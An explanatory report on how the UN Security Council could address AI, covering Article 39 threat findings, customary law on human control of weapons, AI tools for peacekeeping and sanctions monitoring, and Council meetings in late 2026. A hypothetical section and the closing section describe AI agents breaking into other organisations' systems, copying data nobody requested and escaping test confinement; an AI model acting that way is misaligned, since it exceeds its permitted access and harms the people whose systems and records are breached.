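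No member is known to have put such a request to a vote, so there is no recorded American veto. The Charter may offer a way around one. Under Article 27, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI, which covers investigations. In theory this could stop the United States from blocking an inquiry into its own strike, but members have hardly applied the rule for decades, and a permanent member can argue that the matter is not a "dispute" in the Charter's sense. In 1959 the Council sent a subcommittee to make inquiries in Laos despite a Soviet vote against it, after its president ruled that the decision was procedural and so not subject to veto. Only an unusually determined group of members would try either route against the United States today. According to a United Nations transcript, a briefer speaking for aid workers raised the wider problem by asking, "On how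 many investigations did the UN Security Council insist?"

The sceptic therefore better explains why the Council adopted nothing on Minab, and CIC partly agrees, since it also puts political will ahead of institutional machinery. But CIC's description of the third gap needs rewording. Existing mechanisms did identify a responsible side in Libya and Iran, but they could not reconstruct how people and software had reached a decision because militaries and companies held the evidence.

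That weakness matters because the way to prevent another such strike depends on the cause. If an old record was the main cause, the remedy is to update the database. If commanders ignored warnings, the remedy is discipline and training. If Maven made weak intelligence look reliable, other armies that use similar software may have the same problem without knowing it. Any Council member could ask the US ambassador, without a vote, what the system displayed about the school and whether the military has kept the logs. The UN's published summaries of the Council's meetings in February, March and June do not record anyone asking.

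## Threats to the peace and customary law

The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force only after a finding under Article 39 of the UN Charter, most often that a situation threatens the peace. The Center on International Cooperation (CIC) lists this as one of five gaps because the implications of AI for such findings remain "underdeveloped". CIC also argues that by repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control", Council members are helping to form customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states generally do and believe the law requires. Article 39 gives members enough discretion that they could apply it to AI at their next meeting, but it is much harder to turn speeches into custom.

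### What the Council has to find

According to Security Council Report, lawyers generally read the UN Charter as neutral about technology because its main rules on peace and security concern the effects of an act, not the means. Article 2(4) bans the threat or use of force against another state without mentioning any weapon. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the Charter's rules cover any use of force, "regardless of the weapons employed". An air strike on another country is therefore a use of force whether a pilot, a remote operator or a program picked the target. The Council can deal with such a strike without first agreeing on a definition of AI.

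A threat to the peace is the broadest finding the Council can make under Article 39. The Council has linked the term to piracy, drug trafficking and food crises, as de Souza Dias notes in *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations* (2021), a study of cyber operations for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. The Council has found breaches of the peace only in armed confrontations, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. An act of aggression usually means a serious use of military force by one state against another.

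Findings of a threat to the peace are political judgements. Council members vote on them and no court has to approve the result, although the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held in 1995 that the Council must at least stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. A threat to the peace need not be illegal or intended. The difficulty of attributing an AI-enabled attack, another gap CIC identifies, therefore need not stop the Council from finding that the attack threatens the peace, but it becomes a problem when members have to decide whom to sanction. Because the judgement is political, a permanent member can also reject a finding however strong the evidence is.

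The Council can also act before a situation becomes that serious. Article 34 lets it investigate a dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction, to see whether the matter is likely to endanger peace. Legally, a dispute requires one side to make a claim about facts or law and the other to oppose it. A situation is defined more loosely, but de Souza Dias argues that it must still be specific. A single ransomware attack or a series of attacks would qualify, but ransomware in general would be too broad.

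Once the Council makes an Article 39 finding, it can order measures short of force under Article 41. It usually imposes sanctions, which can target states, groups or individuals. It has also used the article to create war crimes tribunals and a fund to pay for damage from an invasion, according to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*. The examples in Article 41 include cutting off "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", and some lawyers read that phrase as covering digital networks.

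Article 42 allows the Council to use force if it considers that measures under Article 41 would be inadequate or have failed. The Council has no army because member states never concluded the agreements to provide it with troops, so it authorises willing states, regional organisations or peacekeepers to act. Article 42 refers to action by air, sea or land forces, and lawyers have not settled whether the Council could use it to authorise a cyber operation.

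### Four precedents and their wording

The UN Security Council has several times had to decide what to call a danger that did not come from one state's army. The table compares its *Resolution 1373* (2001) and *Resolution 1540* (2004) with two later resolutions on disease.

| Resolution | How the Council described the danger | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1373 (2001), terrorism | "Reaffirming" that the 11 September attacks, like all international terrorism, "constitute a threat to international peace and security" | Gave every state binding duties |
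| 1540 (2004), weapons of mass destruction | "Affirming" that their proliferation "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Gave every state binding duties |
| 2177 (2014), Ebola | "Determining" that the extent of the outbreak in Africa "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Called for aid and open borders |
| 2532 (2020), COVID-19 | "Considering" that the extent of the pandemic "is likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" | Demanded a halt to fighting in conflicts on its agenda, and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days |

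In 2001 and 2004, the UN Security Council declared a whole class of conduct a threat to the peace, without naming a country or setting an end date. In 2001, it ordered all states to suppress the financing of terrorism and make it a crime. In 2004, in resolution 1540, it ordered them to give no support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass effective laws against such efforts. In a briefing paper on resolution 1540, the London think tank Chatham House explains that the threat finding allowed the Council to use Chapter VII and set binding rules.

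The finding on Ebola had no such consequence. The resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response* (2014), uses Article 39's verb, "determine", but the Council only encouraged, urged and called for action. It imposed no sanctions and authorised no force. The resolution was still useful. It had 130 co-sponsors, more than any before it, and Pavone, in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, credits the Council with helping to coordinate the response and raise money.

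In resolution 2532, on COVID-19, the Council avoided the word "threat" and used a phrase from Article 33, in Chapter VI. Pavone concludes that the resolution is only a recommendation. This is debatable because the Council "demands" a ceasefire, though it doesn't mention enforcement. COVID-19 had by then killed about half a million people, while Ebola had killed fewer than 3,000 when the Council called it a threat. Relations between Washington and Beijing explain the difference better than the death toll does. According to Pavone, the two governments worked together on the Ebola text. In 2020 they argued over the virus's source and name, and the United States refused any mention of the World Health Organization.

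A 2018 resolution on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is perhaps the most useful model for AI. Pavone points out that the Council identified the armed conflict there, not the disease, as the threat. In a resolution on a specific country, members could likewise treat the war as the threat and add a demand about AI-enabled targeting or disinformation, without having to agree on whether AI itself endangers the peace. A general finding like those the Council made in 2001 and 2004 would meet more resistance. India and Pakistan were among the states that objected in 2004 to the Council making law for all states.

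### An armed group uses AI to make a pathogen

An armed group in a country with a weak government might use a commercial AI model to learn how to grow and spread a dangerous virus. If foreign intelligence services discovered the laboratory before anything escaped, the UN Security Council would have little trouble finding a threat to the peace under Article 39. It has already affirmed that the spread of biological weapons threatens the peace, and in resolution 1540 it expressed grave concern that non-state actors might acquire or use them. Members would only have to apply that general finding to one group. They would not have to prove that AI had helped, which could be difficult because the best evidence would probably be in the developer's logs.

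The Council would address the group, the government of the country where it was working, and the states through which money or equipment had passed. It could freeze the group's assets, ban sales of arms and laboratory supplies to it, and order states to share what they knew. If the local government refused help and the group was close to success, the Council could authorise other states to seize the laboratory under Article 42. A government that wanted outside help could invite troops in without a Council resolution.

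It is less clear what the Council could require of the company that made the model. Resolution 1540 already obliges governments to control materials "related" to these weapons. The definition includes technology only if a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers it, and the same condition would apply to an AI model that gives good laboratory advice. The Council could go further and order all states to make developers test their models for such help, block dangerous requests and keep records. That rule would apply to the whole industry, and the United States, home to several of the leading developers, could veto it. It would also come too late for any model the group had already downloaded.

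If the virus had already spread, members could follow the Ebola precedent and call the outbreak a threat to the peace, though an argument about its origin might delay them as it did in 2020. An independent inquiry would be difficult because the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectorate, though the Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of such weapons at a member state's request. The Council has been wary of such allegations. In November 2022, Russia proposed a commission to investigate its claims about American-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine, and only Russia and China voted for it.

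### A company's AI agent breaks into a ministry

A company's AI agent, sent to gather public statistics, could find a weakness in another country's health ministry and copy patient records that nobody asked it to collect. This is plausible, since iTnews' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks* (2026) links to a report that an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" an Australian Medicare data portal.

If the agent only copied data, the Council would probably not find a threat to the peace. De Souza Dias infers from the Council's practice that a threat needs at least an indirect link to armed conflict, violence or material harm, but allows that serious damage to data alone might one day qualify. The Council would be more likely to find a threat if the agent switched off hospital equipment or part of a power grid. The 2017 NotPetya malware forced staff at the Chernobyl nuclear site to monitor radiation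 by hand, and de Souza Dias describes it as a possible threat to the peace.

The greater danger may be that the victim's government will wrongly assume the company's home state ordered the intrusion, and prepare to retaliate. Article 34 suits this situation because the Council could investigate the friction without first deciding that there was a threat to the peace. The Council could also recommend that the home state have the company stop the agent and preserve its logs, and that the two governments hold a joint inquiry.

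The home state would be the main addressee. It would not normally be responsible for the company's own acts, but it could be responsible for failing to stop them. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. A government may know nothing about an agent that has surprised its developer, but it can hardly claim not to know about it once the victim has complained. De Souza Dias makes a related point about the SolarWinds hack, which the United States blamed on Russia. Even if Russia had no part in the hack, the two governments could have had a dispute over whether Russia had failed to prevent it.

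If the harm was serious enough for the Council to find a threat to the peace, it could order the home state to suspend the agent, order other states to block the agent's access to their networks, or freeze the company's assets. It is uncertain whether the Council could bind the company directly. It has addressed demands to armed groups and individuals, and on one view these are binding, but it normally relies on governments to make companies comply. In the Ebola resolution, it called on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the region but did not order them to. Force under Article 42 would be grossly disproportionate unless the agent was causing deaths that nothing else could stop. If the company were American or Chinese, its government could veto any of the binding measures.

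### Whether to define the threshold

CIC's word "underdeveloped" fits the intrusion far better than the pathogen. Council members could announce in advance which AI-related harms they would treat as a threat, but the permanent members would probably not agree on a text. De Souza Dias raises the option, for digital technology in general, of asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on how the Charter applies. The General Assembly could request one without the permanent members' consent. The Council would still have to make the political judgement even if the Court explained the law.

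A general definition might also do harm, because if members listed particular kinds of attack, a government could argue that anything not on the list was acceptable. De Souza Dias questions whether the Council should make these findings where they would further politicise or militarise digital incidents.

Many governments also seem content to leave the threshold vague. In the letters to the UN about cyber incidents that Security Council Report cites, states complained of violated sovereignty and threats to national security, but none called the incident a use of force or an armed attack. Some governments may fear escalation, and others may want to keep their own operations below the threshold. A sentence about AI in a resolution on a particular war would be easier to negotiate than a definition, and future Council members could cite it as a precedent.

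### How statements can become custom

CIC makes a more ambitious claim about customary law. It argues that the repetition of concepts across Council debates, Assembly resolutions and Secretary-General reports "builds state practice and opinio juris". A customary rule needs both state practice and opinio juris, which is states' belief that the law requires or permits what they do. For example, governments roll out a red carpet for visiting presidents, but this isn't customary law because they do it out of courtesy.

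The standard guide to customary international law is a set of 16 conclusions that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2018. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments use them. Several support CIC. The Commission accepts that words, as well as physical acts, can count as practice, and that public statements on a state's behalf can be evidence of its legal beliefs. It also accepts that an international organisation's resolutions can be evidence of a customary rule or help it develop.

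Under other conclusions, a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, and the practice must be widespread, representative and consistent. Anyone claiming that a rule exists must also establish practice and opinio juris separately. For example, a minister's speech in favour of human control does not automatically prove both what the country's army does and what its government thinks the law requires.

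CIC's three kinds of material therefore carry different weights. A Council member's speech is a state's statement, but a Secretary-General's report is not, even when it draws on governments' submissions. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that "killer robots must have no place in our future". His remark added political pressure but did not express a state's legal view. Company executives and academics who brief the Council do not speak for states either.

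In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised the General Assembly on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Since 1961 the Assembly had repeatedly declared their use illegal. The Court accepted that a series of resolutions may show the gradual evolution of opinio juris, a shared belief that a rule is legally binding. But several of these resolutions had passed with "substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions", so the Court found that they showed deep concern but did not establish opinio juris. It also gave weight to the practice of deterrence, which the nuclear powers and many of their allies still followed.

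### The case for CIC's claim

Human control over weapons has met less opposition than the nuclear resolutions did. Only six states voted against the Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, although the 44 abstentions on AI in nuclear command systems look more like the voting record the Court discounted. Speakers at the Council's December 2024 meeting on AI repeatedly stressed human oversight of military uses, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. Even governments that resist a treaty have accepted part of the idea. In 2019 the states in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed by consensus that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons.

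Agreed statements can quickly become binding rules, as they did in the law on outer space. In December 1963 the Assembly declared unanimously that no state could claim sovereignty over outer space or the moon. A little over three years later, governments put the same principle into a treaty. The Soviet Union and the United States, then the only two countries sending people into space, supported the principle from the start.

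Governments can also strengthen a rule when they defend themselves against an accusation of breaking it. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the Court reasoned that a state confirms the rule when it pleads an exception. A government would be doing something similar if it answered criticism of a strike by insisting that its officers had exercised the control the law requires. That response would be much better evidence of the rule than a general speech about keeping humans in charge.

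### Why divided speeches fall short

Most of what states say in the Council about human control is about policy. A state that says humans should decide is not giving direct evidence of opinio juris unless it also says that international law already requires this. Many of the same governments ask for a treaty, which suggests they think the rule does not yet exist. The International Court of Justice drew a similar inference in 1996, when it read the General Assembly's yearly resolutions as showing a wish for an express ban on nuclear weapons. The inference is not conclusive, because states sometimes write a treaty to record existing custom.

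The governments with the most advanced military AI also disagree, and some have changed their positions. The United States voted for the Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI and against its 2025 successor. Under the Commission's conclusions, a state's practice may carry less weight when it varies. In September 2026 the United States again rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Even a friendly joint statement by four Council members in December 2025 avoided any claim about governance, which the Stimson Center attributes to divisions over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

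How much these objections count depends partly on whose practice matters most. In 1969 the Court held that practice should include that of states whose interests a rule specially affects. The United States and other military powers could argue that these are the countries that build and use AI weapons. Countries where such weapons might be used have just as good a claim, since their people would be at risk. On either view, a rule that both Russia and the United States resisted would be hard to call general.

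Military practice is also hard to interpret. Armies keep most of it secret, and those that require a person to approve strikes may do so because they distrust the software or because commanders want to stay in charge. Unless they act out of a sense of legal duty, their caution is not evidence of opinio juris.

If a customary rule did form, it would not bind a state that had clearly and persistently objected while it was forming. A vote against a resolution is not necessarily such an objection, because a government can dislike a text for other reasons. Repeated debates can help build the rule, but each one also gives opponents another opportunity to put their objection on record.

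CIC's milder claim, that the Council is "contributing to the gradual formation" of custom, is defensible as a description of a possible early stage. Its claim that repetition builds both practice and opinio juris goes beyond the evidence. Its claims that repetition makes some positions harder to defend politically and prepares the way for a treaty are sounder, because neither depends on proving that a customary rule exists.

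### What the law requires today

No treaty in force or settled customary rule requires "meaningful human control" by that name. The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Governments have not agreed on whether it means that a person approves every strike, that a commander limits where and for how long a weapon may search for targets, or only that someone can switch the weapon off. The Pentagon's policy has used a different standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

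The strike on the school in Minab shows why the definition matters. If an officer approved it after a brief look at an outdated record, a person was formally in control, but many supporters of the principle would say the control was not meaningful. A rule that did not settle whether such approval is enough would let almost any army claim to comply.

Humanitarian law already addresses part of this issue. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the International Committee of the Red Cross understands these to be people. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts that distinction and proportionality bind it. Someone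 therefore has to know enough about a weapon's likely effects to make these judgements before using it. A Council member could raise that duty when discussing any strike, without waiting for a new custom to form.

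## AI as a tool for prevention, peacekeeping and sanctions monitoring

The fifth gap identified by the Center on International Cooperation (CIC) is that the Council has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for prevention, mediation, peace operations and sanctions monitoring. CIC expects the permanent members that are developing military AI to resist regulation, and calls these more peaceful uses a "potentially less contested place to begin". That is a fair description of online consultations and office software, but much less true of sanctions monitoring, where better evidence can embarrass a permanent member or its allies.

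### The closed dialogue of 2 September 2026

Council members held a closed informal interactive dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict on 2 September 2026, a week before the Center on International Cooperation (CIC) published its report. CIC gives the date and subject but does not name the convenor, the briefers or any tool they demonstrated. France probably convened and chaired the dialogue, since the Council president normally does so and, according to the United Nations, France held the presidency that month. The weekly round-up from the UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs, DPPA (2026), covers events in Haiti, Libya and Sudan in those days but does not mention the dialogue.

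The meeting modestly supports CIC's claim, since members were willing to hold it. But it was closed, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone objected.

Several parts of the UN were already using or testing such tools. The DPPA Innovation Cell's *Digital Dialogues* describes a small team that runs computer-assisted exercises to identify emerging causes of conflict. The team also trains political officers to use generative AI for analysis and preparing briefings. In May 2026, the UN's preventive diplomacy centre for Central Asia presented this work to trainees from the region and Afghanistan (UNRCCA, 2026).

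| Tool | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mission incident databases and maps | Show where attacks and threats are concentrated | In use; automated prediction is less established |
| Large online consultations | Collect and compare hundreds of people's answers | Used in real peace processes, one event at a time |
| Social media analysis | Finds false claims and incitement | In use, where platforms allow access to data |
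| Satellite images and ship tracking | Help investigators find sanctions breaches | In use; automated detection comes largely from outside researchers |
| Conflict forecasting | Estimates future deaths or the risk of an outbreak | Outside researchers publish monthly forecasts; the UN runs foresight exercises |
| Radio analysis | Turns broadcasts into searchable text | Piloted in Uganda |
| Generative AI for political officers | Summarises material and helps draft briefings | Training under way; new applications in pilots |

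### Forecasting new wars is harder than forecasting old ones

One of the best-known forecasting systems is VIEWS, which researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run outside the UN. They train statistical models on records of past conflict deaths and on other data, such as information about political institutions and the economy. They combine the models to estimate how many people will die in fighting in each country in each of the next 36 months. For Africa and the Middle East, they also make forecasts for squares of land about 55 kilometres across.

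Recent violence is usually the best predictor of future violence. A model can therefore score well by predicting that a country at war this month will still be at war next month, which Council members already know. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting an outbreak of violence in a previously peaceful country the "hard problem". They tried to solve it by using software to sort more than four million newspaper articles by topic and look for changes that tend to come before violence.

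In a 2022 study, Samuel Bazzi and colleagues tried to predict local violence in Colombia and Indonesia using unusually good data, with two decades of local records and hundreds of possible risk factors. Their models reliably identified the places where violence persisted but were poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalation a year ahead. The researchers concluded that even in these favourable cases, the models fell short of a workable early-warning system.

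In Liberia, Robert Blair and colleagues used surveys of rural communities to predict local violence two years ahead, then checked the predictions against what happened. For a pair of communities where only one experienced violence, the models gave that community the higher risk score 65 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the definition of violence. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The models are accurate enough to help decide where to send a limited number of patrols, but not to justify a deployment by themselves.

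These studies predate the AI models of 2026, which can read far more local reporting in far more languages and may well do better. But new wars will still be hard to predict, because they are rare and because governments and armed groups try to hide their plans.

### A worked illustration of false alarms

In an invented example, a model covers 50 countries for 20 months, which makes 1,000 country-months, and conflict breaks out in 20 of them. The model catches 80 per cent of the outbreaks and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 980 country-months.

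| | Outbreak | No outbreak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives a warning | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Model gives no warning | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 warnings are right, about one in seven. The model is still correct in 898 of the 1,000 cases, so its developer could advertise it as 90 per cent accurate, but a model that never issued a warning would be correct in 98 per cent of them.

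The developer could adjust the model to issue fewer warnings. If it then wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of quiet months but caught half of the outbreaks, it would give about 20 false warnings and 10 true ones. One warning in three would be right, but the model would miss ten outbreaks instead of four.

The better version depends on what a warning leads to. If an official just telephones a mission to check, six wasted calls for every useful one are well worth making. But if the Council discusses a country in public, the government concerned will object to false alarms, and members will soon ignore the warnings. A warning that prompts successful mediation will also look false afterwards, because the predicted war never comes, so these systems are hard to evaluate once people start acting on them.

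### Online consultations in peace talks

Mediators have used AI to hear from many more people than could meet in person. In June 2020 the UN envoy for Yemen consulted more than 500 Yemenis online over two days. The UN mission in Libya then held several sessions, each with about 1,000 participants, alongside the political talks of 2020 and 2021.

Participants answer an open question on their phones. The software shows each person a sample of the others' answers and asks which they agree with. It uses these votes to estimate how much support each answer would have in the whole group. The moderator sees the result within minutes and can ask a follow-up question while everyone is still online. More recently, researchers have used AI to help interpret consultations with young people in Yemen and the South Caucasus, according to United Nations University.

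The effect on a peace process is harder to measure than the number of participants. The national elections scheduled for December 2021 during Libya's talks did not take place. More than four years later, on 30 August 2026, the UN mission hosted the signing of an agreement on the electoral commission and the legal framework for a vote, according to the same DPPA round-up. The mediators knew more about what Libyans wanted, but the politicians and armed groups who could block an election still had reasons to do so.

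Participants are also unlikely to be representative of the country's population. People without a phone, a signal or enough confidence in the UN do not take part, and the software cannot estimate their views. *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (Wählisch and Kufus, 2025) describes new possibilities and critical challenges in such dialogues and proposes a framework for running them. Wählisch previously led the Innovation Cell, so he has first-hand experience of the practice but is not an independent evaluator.

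*Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking*, from the Finnish mediation organisation CMI, warns that AI can entrench bias and further erode confidence among the parties. In private talks, a rebel commander who suspects that a foreign company's software is processing the conversation may say less, even if the software is secure. Public consultations carry less of this risk because participants already expect others to read their answers. Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025) has a chapter on human-led processes that technology could inadvertently damage.

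### Radio, social media and mission maps

In much of rural Africa, people use local radio to air grievances that never appear online. In a pilot in the 2010s, the UN's data laboratory in Kampala, Uganda, worked with speech researchers to turn radio broadcasts into searchable text in Luganda, Acholi and Ugandan English. The software looked for chosen words, and human analysts listened to the passages it found. The analysts were essential because the transcripts contained many errors and the developers had little recorded speech to train the software on. Speech recognition has since improved, but an analyst still has to judge whether a caller is making a threat, quoting one or joking.

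Social media analysis is closer to routine work, and the Council has given it a clear purpose. Security Council Report says that by June 2024, members had dealt with false information or hate speech in their work on countries including the Central African Republic, Somalia and South Sudan. It also cites Sudan, where harmful posts reportedly fuelled violence that killed dozens of people, and Ethiopia, where aid workers persuaded social media companies to remove threats against them. A tool that finds such posts sooner can protect staff even if there is no agreement on how to govern AI.

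Peacekeepers combine this material with reports from patrols, local officials and residents. Many missions use a database called SAGE, in which staff record the time, place, type and suspected perpetrator of each incident. Commanders can then see attacks on a map and compare them with the positions of their units. In August 2021, India announced that it was spending about $1.6 million to help the UN introduce a newer platform, Unite Aware, in Cyprus, Mali, Somalia and South Sudan. That month the Council recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for peacekeeping, according to Global Issues.

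An incident map's accuracy depends on the reports used to make it. Peacekeepers hear more about villages near their bases and passable roads, so a model trained on their records may favor the places they already visit. A remote district can look calm because nobody has been there. Missions can partly correct for this by recording where patrols went and found nothing, and by sending some patrols to places the model rates as safe.

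The public evidence that these systems collect and display information is much stronger than the evidence that they save lives. A fair test would compare similar areas with and without a tool, or introduce the tool in stages, and measure how quickly peacekeepers responded and how many civilians were harmed. The open questions listed by the UN's staff college, UNSSC, include how people working on peace already use AI.

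### Sanctions monitoring is the hardest case for CIC

Monitoring sanctions on North Korea shows what the technology can do and how Council members react to it. In 2017 the Council capped the country's imports of refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels a year and banned it from selling fishing rights. The Council's panel of experts used satellite images and ships' tracking signals to identify tankers that took on fuel at sea and delivered it to North Korean ports. The images did not show how much fuel was on board, so investigators calculated deliveries assuming the tankers were a third, half or nine-tenths full. The total was therefore uncertain, and China and Russia disputed the claim that North Korea had broken the cap.

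AI helped outside researchers monitor the fishing ban. In a 2020 study, Jaeyoon Park and colleagues combined ship signals, radar, images of lights at night and ordinary satellite photographs, and trained software to recognise trawlers working in pairs, which form a distinctive pattern from above. They found more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin fishing in North Korean waters in 2017 and about 700 in 2018. Many had not been broadcasting their positions publicly, so a search of tracking signals alone would have missed them.

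The same method could help a panel search customs records for unusual prices, or for a company that suddenly begins trading in a restricted part. Software is good at narrowing millions of records to a few hundred suspicious ones. An investigator then has to get the contracts and find out who owns the company, because unusual trade is often legal.

In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel's mandate, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining, and the panel closed at the end of April. AI had nothing to do with the veto, which followed months of accusations that Russia was buying North Korean weapons in breach of the sanctions. Better monitoring did not save the panel, and a more capable one would have given Russia at least as much reason to close it. Eleven governments later created a monitoring team outside the UN, which can use satellite images but does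 not report to the Council with a UN panel's authority.

Other panels may have more freedom to use new software. Where no permanent member is closely involved, an existing mandate to investigate arms or money often covers its use, so the experts can start without going back to the Council for approval.

### Host governments and personal data

Peacekeeping tools are also less neutral than they may look. According to Security Council Report, France, the United Kingdom and the United States generally favour an active approach to protecting civilians, while China and Russia put more weight on sovereignty and on limiting how missions interpret their mandates. In a September 2025 Council debate on peace operations, one speaker wanted AI to help "assess the effectiveness of our responses" and insisted that mandates reflect the views of host states, according to the United Nations.

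A peacekeeping mission normally needs the host government's consent, and that government may itself threaten civilians. South Sudan's government long resisted UN surveillance drones. In June 2023, Mali's military rulers told the UN mission to leave, and it left by the end of the year. Mali was one of the four countries chosen for Unite Aware. When a mission leaves, the UN loses most of the patrols and local contacts that supplied the mission's data.

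António Guterres submitted his review of UN peace operations on 20 August 2026, according to United Nations Peace Operations' *Review on the future of all forms of UN peace operations*. The review gave priority to closing the technology gap and, as DPPA (2026) reports, also called for stronger partnerships with host states. These aims can conflict, because a government that shares its data with a mission may ask to see the mission's data in return, including reports about its own soldiers.

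Personal data that the UN collects for a good reason can endanger people long afterwards. The UN refugee agency and Bangladesh jointly collected data on Rohingya refugees who had fled Myanmar's army. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had given Myanmar details of at least 830,000 of them. It said many refugees had not given informed consent, while the agency said it had asked their permission. AI increases this risk because it can connect records that seem harmless separately, such as a voice on the radio, a phone's location and a place on an aid list.

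UN organisations adopted common principles on personal data in 2018 and on the ethical use of AI in 2022. The AI principles include a defined purpose, fairness, privacy and human oversight. These rules are sensible, but outsiders have little power to enforce them. The UN is generally immune from lawsuits in national courts, so someone wrongly labelled as dangerous by a UN system has few places to complain. Missions could do more by deleting raw recordings early, keeping names out of shared maps and letting an independent reviewer inspect errors.

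### Suppliers and shrinking budgets

Companies own many of the tools and much of the data. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a service that researchers and election monitors had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Governments can also cut off access. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government programme. A UN panel that depended on the same images could lose them during an investigation that the US government disliked.

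The UN can reduce this dependence by buying from several suppliers, insisting on the right to export its data, and running freely downloadable models on its own servers. But it would have to pay for equipment and skilled staff, and it is short of money. In October 2025, UN officials said they would send home about a quarter of the troops and police in nine peacekeeping missions, or 13,000 to 14,000 people, because member states had not paid enough. DPPA supports preventive diplomacy and mediation partly through a voluntary fund, and in its early September round-up it thanked Slovakia for contributing €30,000.

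Budget cuts make software more attractive as a substitute for people, and it can save time on translation, summaries and first searches of large files. But in the illustration above, someone would have to check 114 warnings to find the 16 real ones. A mission that closes a base to save money loses the people who could make those checks, and often the means to act on what they find.

### Whether better warning would change what the Council does

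The Council already has trouble acting on warnings it believes. On 17 February 2022, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken told members how Russia was likely to invade Ukraine. The invasion began a week later, and Russia then used its veto as a permanent member to block a resolution deploring it.

In Sudan, the Council acted on a warning but did not enforce its decision. In June 2024 it voted 14–0, with Russia abstaining, to demand that the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, end their siege of El Fasher, a city in Darfur. Researchers at Yale University publicly tracked the siege using satellite images. The city fell in October 2025, and survivors described mass killings. Council members had known for more than a year which city was in danger and who was besieging it, but they had not agreed to send a force or to put enough pressure on the group's foreign supporters.

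Council members keep returning to this problem, and in July 2026 they debated early warning and how the Council could more consistently use its powers to settle disputes peacefully, according to Global Issues. More accurate forecasts could help members decide which of several tense countries deserves attention first. They could also make it harder for members to say afterwards that nobody had warned them. But they would not give a member that supports one side a reason to restrain that side.

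Early action has worked when the politics allowed it. In December 1992, with war under way in Bosnia, the Council sent peacekeepers to Macedonia before any fighting began there. Macedonia's government had asked for them, and no permanent member objected. The force grew to about 1,000 troops, who patrolled the borders and reported on tensions. The country stayed out of the wars around it. The mission ended in 1999, when China vetoed an extension weeks after Macedonia recognised Taiwan.

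AI warnings are therefore likely to be most useful to people who can act without a new Council decision. A mission commander with a mandate to protect civilians can move a patrol overnight, and an envoy can call both sides before a local dispute spreads.

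## September to December 2026: what the Council has done since

In the three months after the Center on International Cooperation (CIC) published its report, the Council held public meetings on terrorists' use of AI, the risks of the most advanced models, technology at sea, and conflict resolution during rapid technological change. An informal group of Council experts on technology met for the first time in November, which is the clearest change in how the Council works since the report. The permanent members still disagreed about who should make rules for AI.

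### A terrorism statement and its language on technology

On 11 September, two days after CIC's report came out, the Council marked 25 years since the attacks on the United States. According to a UN News preview carried by Global Issues, speakers were expected to focus on militants' growing use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms to recruit people and plan attacks. The preview also said members were "set to adopt" a presidential statement, their first on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over new language on technology and references to specific groups.

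The preview does not confirm the adoption or give the wording, so it is better evidence of the negotiation than of the result. Members were arguing over technology even in counter-terrorism, the subject on which they had dealt with it most consistently since 2001. An agreed line on AI would be useful to later drafters because the Council's October 2024 statement on science does not mention AI. A penholder could reuse the line in a resolution on any country where terrorist groups operate.

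### Why France brought frontier AI to the Council

France used its presidency to hold a ministerial briefing on 23 September, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired it. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Security Council Report's assessment that the briefing was the first Council meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

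The immediate reason was a series of incidents in which AI agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems when they should have been confined to tests. Barrot explained his decision a month later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article for the French journal Le Grand Continent. He wrote that models acting outside their designers' limits are a very real threat, and that it would be naive to think governments had heard about every incident.

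France also argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. According to the Center on International Cooperation's October follow-up, this was the reason for bringing the subject within the Council's remit.

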